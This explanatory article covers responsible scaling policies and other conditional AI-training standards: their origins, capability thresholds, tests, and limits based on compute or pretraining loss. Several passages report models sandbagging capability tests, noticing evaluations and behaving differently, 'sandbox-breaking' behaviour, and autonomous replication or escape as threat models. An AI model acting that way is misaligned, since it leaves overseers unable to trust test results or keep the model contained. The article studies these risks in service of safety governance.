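# Standards that make further AI training conditional on demonstrated safety

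## What these standards are and where they came from

A conditional standard allows an AI developer to train past a stated level of capability only once stated safeguards are in place. Suppose a company tests its newest model and finds that it can guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon, and that a skilled criminal group could still break into the company's servers and copy the model. Under a conditional standard, the company trains no more capable model until its security can stop such a group. It may then continue up to the next stated level, where stricter requirements apply.

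The best-known conditional standards are documents that companies write to bind themselves. ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the idea in September 2023 and called such a document a responsible scaling policy (RSP). The group announced its new name, METR, that December. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. "Safety framework" is a general term for all of them, but not every safety framework is a conditional standard, because a company can tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards without promising to hold back training.

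### How a developer builds and releases a model

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a thief can run it without the developer's knowledge and without the developer's filters and monitoring.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress at this stage, and that later techniques draw out abilities the model already has. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes RL as the stage that teaches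 models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Pretraining is the slowest and most expensive part of the work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so the start of a pretraining run is a natural moment for a developer to check whether it may go ahead.

Deployment means putting a model to use, and ARC Evals and Anthropic both counted use by a company's own staff as well as by customers. Anthropic used "scaling" for any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. ARC Evals included better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A developer can therefore scale without starting a new pretraining run.

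### Conditions on training and conditions on release

A condition on release bars a developer from putting a model into use until certain safeguards work, while a condition on training bars it from making a more capable model. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) justified having both by distinguishing two kinds of risk. Deployment risks arise when people use a model. Containment risks arise from merely possessing one, because someone might steal it or it might escape while staff work with it. Anthropic's deployment measures therefore governed when it could release a model, and its containment measures governed when it could train one or continue training.

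A safety condition that applies only to release leaves a gap, because a terrorist could steal and use a model that has no customers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which gives some protection while users reach the model through the developer's own servers, but very little once someone else holds the weights. Anthropic judged that further training could almost certainly remove such refusals for less than one per cent of the original training cost.

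A stolen model may also become dangerous later, even if it looked safe when it was stolen, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to ARC Evals, made this point in *We're Not Ready* in the autumn of 2023 and concluded that training models even slightly bigger than those of the day added to the risk. His example of "totally mis-aimed regulation" was a law that restricts the deployment of language models but not their training.

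Many companies have nonetheless written firmer conditions on release than on training, although the two kinds of condition are about equally common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published policies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI have only the condition on deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA have only the one on development. The conditions differ more in what triggers them. OpenAI, for instance, has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. A model that reaches High needs robust safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, but during development it needs only "appropriate security controls". OpenAI requires the fuller safeguards during development only when a model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model.

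Companies sometimes hold back training itself. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 share filing, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft.

### ARC Evals and the first policies

ARC Evals, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, outlined the idea before it had a name for it. Beth Barnes, who ran the group, gave a talk in 2023 titled *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. An early ARC Evals home page described voluntary standards that the group might propose to AI companies, with certificates for those that showed commitment to making their systems safe "before building or deploying them". The page also outlined possible requirements for developers whose models passed a test of their ability to survive and copy themselves without human help. These requirements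 covered security against theft, monitoring and alignment, meaning that a model reliably does what its developers and users intend.

That sketch already contained a threshold, a test and a set of safeguards. It had no worked-out rule for a company that failed to meet the requirements, and the group was not yet sure it would establish standards at all.

Anthropic published first, with a policy that took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals posted the general idea. But Anthropic said it wrote its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, was developing with ARC Evals. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment or do both whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It arranged those procedures in AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American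 biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's short summary, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, also argues that a developer has a commercial reason to solve a safety problem if it must do so before scaling further.

ARC Evals followed on 26 September with *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. By its definition, an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures. It also specifies the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those measures improve. The group named five components of a good policy:

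- Limits: the observations about dangerous capabilities which would indicate that further scaling is, or may well be, unsafe. Most companies now call these capability thresholds.
- Protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures by which it catches early warning signs promptly.
- Response: what it does if a model passes a limit and protections cannot catch up quickly. The developer should be prepared to pause further improvements and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution.
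- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it carries out its commitments, how outsiders can verify this and criticise the policy, and how it avoids rushed or opaque changes to the text.

The response component turns a programme of testing and protection into a conditional standard. Without it, a company may test carefully but not commit to any action if its safeguards fall short.

ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

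ARC Evals gave two examples, which it offered as illustrations and best guesses. The first was about biological weapons. ARC Evals reasoned that someone with enough expertise could probably build such a weapon already, so the danger is that a future model could make that expertise widely available, for instance by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. The developer of such a model would need to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get this help, and that no malicious actor could steal the weights or otherwise get around the restrictions.

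If a developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. If it can prevent both, it may keep the model in service. ARC Evals thought this option important because the same knowledge would probably also help medical research.

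The second example was autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Criminals or hostile states could turn a model with this ability into a computer worm that spreads by deceiving people and exploiting faulty software. ARC Evals thought such systems might grow to millions of copies and, with the support of even a few humans, be impractical to shut down. The main safeguard is again security, this time against theft by outsiders and possibly escape by the model itself. A developer that found this ability in a model before its own security was adequate would confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

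For some conceivable capabilities, the group thought no adequate protection was yet achievable. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so bring that danger closer, the safeguards might depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody can predict. A policy could then commit the developer to an indefinite pause, possibly lasting years, although the same rule could require only a few weeks of security work for other capabilities.

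### What ARC Evals claimed for the idea

ARC Evals wanted to win over two opposing groups. One thought AI could be extremely dangerous and favoured measures such as a moratorium. The other thought it was too early to worry and wanted to keep building more advanced systems, partly to learn what the dangers were. Both can accept a conditional standard without changing their forecasts, because development continues unless dangerous capabilities appear, and halts if they do.

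This holds only if the tests are accurate enough, a condition that ARC Evals itself noted. The two groups also face different risks from a bad test, since a false alarm would delay the optimists, while a missed danger would allow training that a moratorium would have prevented. ARC Evals acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building ones that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

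The group expected that good policies, if widely adopted, would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with "business as usual". It also hoped companies would gain experience that regulators could later draw on. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs to replace regulation.

That last statement took its present form after criticism. In the September text, ARC Evals had called RSPs one of the most promising paths forward and a "pragmatic middle ground" between the two groups. Some readers worried that ARC Evals would seem to be recommending RSPs in place of regulation, or in place of an immediate pause even if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. On 26 October 2023, ARC Evals edited the post to remove both phrases and add the sentences on regulation. It also weakened its claim that adopting an RSP signals that a developer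 would recognise danger and react. The edited post says adoption should ideally be a reliable signal of how likely the developer is to do so.

In the same weeks, supporters of the idea were arguing over how it related to a pause. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger summed the rule up as "evaluation-gated scaling" in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), and preferred it to the campaign for a pause, which he thought lacked a coherent policy. Christiano was more reserved in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He guessed that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but thought a durable, enforced, worldwide pause that included computing hardware would cut it further. He expected such a pause to have serious drawbacks and be politically difficult. He also had doubts about the name, since he thought a private company that still imposed a one per cent risk of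 human extinction could hardly call its scaling "responsible".

Karnofsky wrote that if the choice were his alone, the world would pause immediately. He supported RSPs because he expected far more people to agree to pause under certain conditions than to pause immediately, and because agreement on some conditions leaves room to add others later. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Two of the people who did most to shape the idea therefore thought a stricter measure would be safer if the world would adopt it, and their case for conditional standards rests largely on what companies and governments could be persuaded to accept.

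Three years later, the idea returned as a proposal for the whole industry. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on frontier developers, the companies whose AI is at or near the most capable in the world, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him and connected the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement made that September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*.

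### Main dates

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals publishes its post on responsible scaling policies.
- 4 December 2023: ARC Evals announces its new name, METR.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- 24 February 2026: Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect.
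- 29 September 2026: President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 22 November 2026: Pachocki proposes common limits for frontier developers.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announces a delay in pretraining the company's next flagship model.

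## How a capability threshold is defined and tested

A conditional standard works only if the developer can tell when a model has reached the level that calls for stronger safeguards. Companies set that level by describing how a catastrophe could happen and working out what a model would have to be able to do to make it more likely. That ability becomes the threshold. Companies can rarely test for it directly, so they choose an easier test that a model should pass before it has the ability, try to draw out its best performance, and then decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Every step requires judgement, whether the threshold concerns biological weapons or the automation of AI research.

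### From a threat to a written threshold

Developers use the term "threat model" for an account of how a catastrophe could happen. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a threat model as a combination of actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm.

A capability threshold should be based on whether a model can remove the bottleneck to causing harm. For biological weapons, that bottleneck is expertise, as in ARC Evals' example. Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that a model that supplied this expertise could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides creating a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release, and OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at each stage.

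The danger of automated AI research is that it would leave developers less time to respond to risks. Its threat model involves no attacker or weapon. Anthropic expects that AI systems that greatly speed up AI research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks would emerge faster than its staff could identify and deal with them.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under these criteria, OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Autonomous replication was one of ARC Evals' two original examples, but Anthropic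 downgraded it in 2024 from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a prompt for further testing, and OpenAI lists it among the abilities that need more research before they can have a threshold.

A threshold for "help" also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's biological assistance with what a person could do using the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. If a company instead compared each model with the previous one, it might find only a small improvement each time and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

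### The current definitions side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's definitions come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but in August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* nonetheless applied the existing Critical threshold for cyberattacks to a new model. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its definitions below come from version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

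| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: the model replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. |
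| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention. | High: the model is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: it fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, for several months running. |
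| Google DeepMind | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | AI use has substantially accelerated AI progress, or a model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost. |

The definitions of biological thresholds are similar, and all depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningful" without specifying how much more likely success must become.

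The companies differ more on AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress, while OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up. A company whose progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but still be far from OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, would apply sooner, but it requires only stronger security.

### How Anthropic's AI-research threshold changed

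In October 2024, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could either do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or dramatically speed up scaling. It split these into two thresholds in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments more subjective than the company would like.

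Two weeks later, Anthropic stopped using the entry-level researcher as its threshold. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The timing makes it look as if Anthropic abandoned the old threshold because models were about to reach it. But Version 3.0 also added a separate threshold for AI systems with the opportunity to sabotage their developer, which covers some of Anthropic's earlier concerns about automated researchers.

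Readers soon noticed that the new wording could mean either twice as much progress in AI capabilities or researchers who are twice as productive. Anthropic chose progress in April. On the productivity reading, the company would have been far past the threshold by the autumn. By then, employees who used its most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), though those figures come from informal polls and interviews and may be too high. METR, meanwhile, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at only 1.9 times their earlier rate.

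In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if the usual sources of progress ran out and AI tools only made up the loss, keeping progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have halved. Its reason was that the pace might then stay constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

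The resulting definition can apply in two ways. Under the first, models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That progress is also twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
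- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Twice the rate" here means two ordinary years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined factor of 9. At twice the rate, the factor for the year would be 9 × 9 = 81.

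### Warning tests below the threshold

Companies test for easier capabilities that a model would need before it could reach a biological or AI-research threshold, because they cannot test for either threshold directly. They cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, and they cannot measure a year of doubled progress until the year is over.

In 2024, Anthropic chose a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours as a preliminary check for its AI research threshold. A model that could not do these tasks could hardly replace a researcher, so failure was enough to show that it had not reached the threshold. Passing did not prove that a model had reached it, but required Anthropic to test for the threshold itself and specify the matching safeguards in more detail.

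OpenAI similarly runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A model that stays below those scores may need no further study. For other models, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. The framework does not specify the tests or the scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points this out and refers readers to the reports that OpenAI issues with each model.

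### How much time a warning gives

A warning helps only if it comes early enough. Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It would set the warning level so that effective compute still had to grow about sixfold before a model became dangerous.

In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test. Anthropic does not find out until the next test, after effective compute has grown fourfold. Only a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 remains of the sixfold margin.

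How long that lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, a rise by a factor *k* takes 12 × log *k* ÷ log *g* months. At tenfold growth a year, close to the ninefold growth in Anthropic's illustration, the fourfold rise takes about 7 months and the sixfold rise about 9. That leaves the company about 2 months to finish its tests and either strengthen its safeguards or stop.

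| Growth in effective compute per year | Months for a fourfold rise | Months for a sixfold rise | Months left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.4 |
| 10-fold | 7.2 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| 30-fold | 4.9 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

Doubling the rate of progress, in Anthropic's sense, turns tenfold growth into hundredfold growth over the same period. A company that reached the AI-research threshold would therefore have half as much warning of all the other dangers, unless it tested more often or widened the margin.

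Anthropic's first policy also required a test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. If these tests were just as thorough, they would leave 6.3 months at tenfold growth and 1.7 months at hundredfold growth. But Anthropic found the schedule too tight for good work and lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024.

Anthropic gave up the sixfold margin at the same time. The arithmetic above assumes that a company knows how far a given test score is below the danger level, and Anthropic found that it did not know this. It reported that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin, because current techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. The policy now described more accurately what Anthropic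 could measure, but outsiders lost a figure they could use to check the company.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. Otherwise, a model that declines to discuss a pathogen would appear to lack the knowledge, though a skilled user or someone who stole the model might get past the refusal. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests should include fine-tuning, since anyone could then fine-tune the model.

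Even a careful test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. OpenAI therefore treats each result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. In 2024 Anthropic tried to account for this limit by requiring that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. The requirement took into account that a thief might spend months improving a stolen copy.

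Practice has fallen short of these aims. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. The first policy had set aside one per cent of compute for elicitation. Under the 2024 version, testers were instead to match the effort they would expect from a potential attacker, a standard that is closer to the actual danger but harder for an outsider to verify.

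### How the companies decide

At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group considers the scores and other available evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

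Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has set out its reasoning in regular Risk Reports, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report Anthropic published with the model in November 2026, includes a test related to novel biological weapons. Teams of experts used the model to work on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. On that problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an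 earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes these results, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it. This is a serious weakness, because if nobody sets the score in advance, a company can judge each modest improvement to be not quite enough.

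For the AI-research threshold, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in August 2026, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

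METR carried out this review as part of a wider investigation of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, and published both on 5 November. METR's own estimate from that investigation is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of two is well within the range. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz records in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

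Anthropic stated in its system card of 9 November that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, Zinner reports, the company told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model, while the definition also covers a doubling that Anthropic merely expects. Including expectations makes sense for a warning, since benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. But Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so readers cannot check the forecast.

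### Why tests often fail to settle the matter

Simple tests stop being informative once models pass them. A multiple-choice virology exam can show that a weak model knows too little to be dangerous. When a strong model passes, that reassurance is gone, but the result does not prove that the model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Anthropic described this position as a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained version 3.0 of its policy. Its models had come close enough to some thresholds that it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A company can do that on its own, but governments and competitors are unlikely to accept a burdensome restriction on the same uncertain evidence.

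More realistic studies could narrow the uncertainty, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

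That result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to about four people in one and five in the other, far too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial suggests that the leading models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But by the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Even if a study of this kind shows that a model is safe, it doesn't establish whether the model's successor is.

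A model's behaviour may also change when it detects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

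The particular worry with capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could. OpenAI's approach is to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Assuming an upper bound is safer than relying on a misleading score, but it again replaces measurement with judgement.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

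Some critics object that capability thresholds measure what a model can do rather than how likely people are to be harmed, which is what society cares about. Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French organisation, argued in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that developers should, like other dangerous industries, first state how much risk is tolerable, preferably as a probability and a severity. Developers would then use that limit to determine which capability levels matter and which safeguards each level requires.

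A threshold might instead be a limit on risk, such as a rule that a model may add no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over a thousand people. Such a limit would make explicit how much risk a company accepts, which present definitions leave unstated. OpenAI, for instance, states how severe a harm must be to count, but not what probability of that harm it would accept. Google DeepMind's biological definition refers to "expected harm", which is a measure of risk, but gives no figure. A stated probability would also let outsiders compare a company's tolerance for risk with that of, say, a nuclear regulator.

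The hard part is estimating the probability. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from one per cent to two. If ten groups a year make an attempt, the model adds an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year. If one group tries every ten years, it adds 0.001. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows that even the change in the chance of success is hard to measure. A company could therefore get almost any answer by choosing convenient assumptions.

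Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung accepted much of this reply in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They thought risk thresholds were the better foundation in principle, but too hard to evaluate reliably to be the main basis for decisions. They recommended that companies state a tolerable level of risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a model. They thought regulators should eventually set the tolerable level, since the public bears the risk.

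## Limits set on a single number: compute, pretraining loss and capability indices

Months of testing in 2026 did not settle whether Anthropic had reached its own AI-research threshold. Some researchers would therefore prefer a limit on a single number that every company could report. People can check whether a figure has passed a limit without having to interpret a word such as "significantly". Developers can also calculate some figures before or during training, whereas they usually discover a dangerous ability by testing a finished model. The main candidates are the computation used in training, the model's pretraining loss, and an index that combines its scores on many benchmarks.

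### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for pretraining is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. A model with one trillion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers choose both quantities before a run starts, so they know in advance whether the run would exceed a limit.

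California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosures that December. Crossing the threshold triggers safety duties under these laws but is not forbidden. A conditional standard could use the same measure as a stopping point.

A fixed limit on compute becomes looser every year, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year. A model that needs 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would need 10²⁶ in two years, so a limit of 10²⁶ would then allow it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the line for large developers to 10²⁵. That tenfold cut would offset about two years of threefold improvement (log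 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1), or about one year if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research.

The present threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, and many with far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. His colleague Jared Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without crossing the threshold, even if nothing restricted the speed of its research.

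OpenAI also departed from the trend of ever larger runs with GPT-5, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimated took less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), which reported the estimate, attributed the change to a chip shortage and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that laws on frontier AI relied largely on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

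Counting one training run also leaves out the experiments that produce better algorithms and the computation that generates artificial training data. Because both need compute, Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve capabilities. Its definition is deliberately too broad, because companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as something else, but it leaves room for safety research. Such a limit would also slow algorithmic progress, since it covers the experiments. However, an inspector would have to check how a company uses all its computers, which is much harder than counting the operations in one run.

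### What pretraining loss measures

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would limit how well a model has learned to predict, whatever amount of compute that took. At each point in a text, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss over a text of *N* tokens is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

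loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(next token, given the earlier ones)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of *e*^−0.91, or 40 per cent.

OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. Most of the values below come from Pachocki's post, and the figure for the unreleased model comes from 机器之心. The percentages follow from the formula.

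| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could converse fluently. |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics. |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. |
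| 0.732 | 48% | OpenAI had an unreleased model at this level in November 2026. |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but does not know which. |

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because benchmarks go out of date. Those that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, since models were scoring close to the maximum, but loss still distinguished one model from the next.

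Kaplan, who replied on 4 December, agreed that loss has advantages. It summarises a wide range of abilities and may indicate some that nobody has tested for. It is also available before the RL stage, which may carry its own risks. A developer can measure it partway through pretraining and stop the run if it reaches a set limit.

### Pachocki's proposed limits

Pachocki is particularly concerned that AI will speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which answered one long-standing question after another. He thinks a similar rush of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. OpenAI's loss already fell steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, although AI contributed meaningfully to the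 design of its latest models. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring as well, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

He therefore proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow. He also wants companies to agree, by the time they first use such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the safety case for each one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

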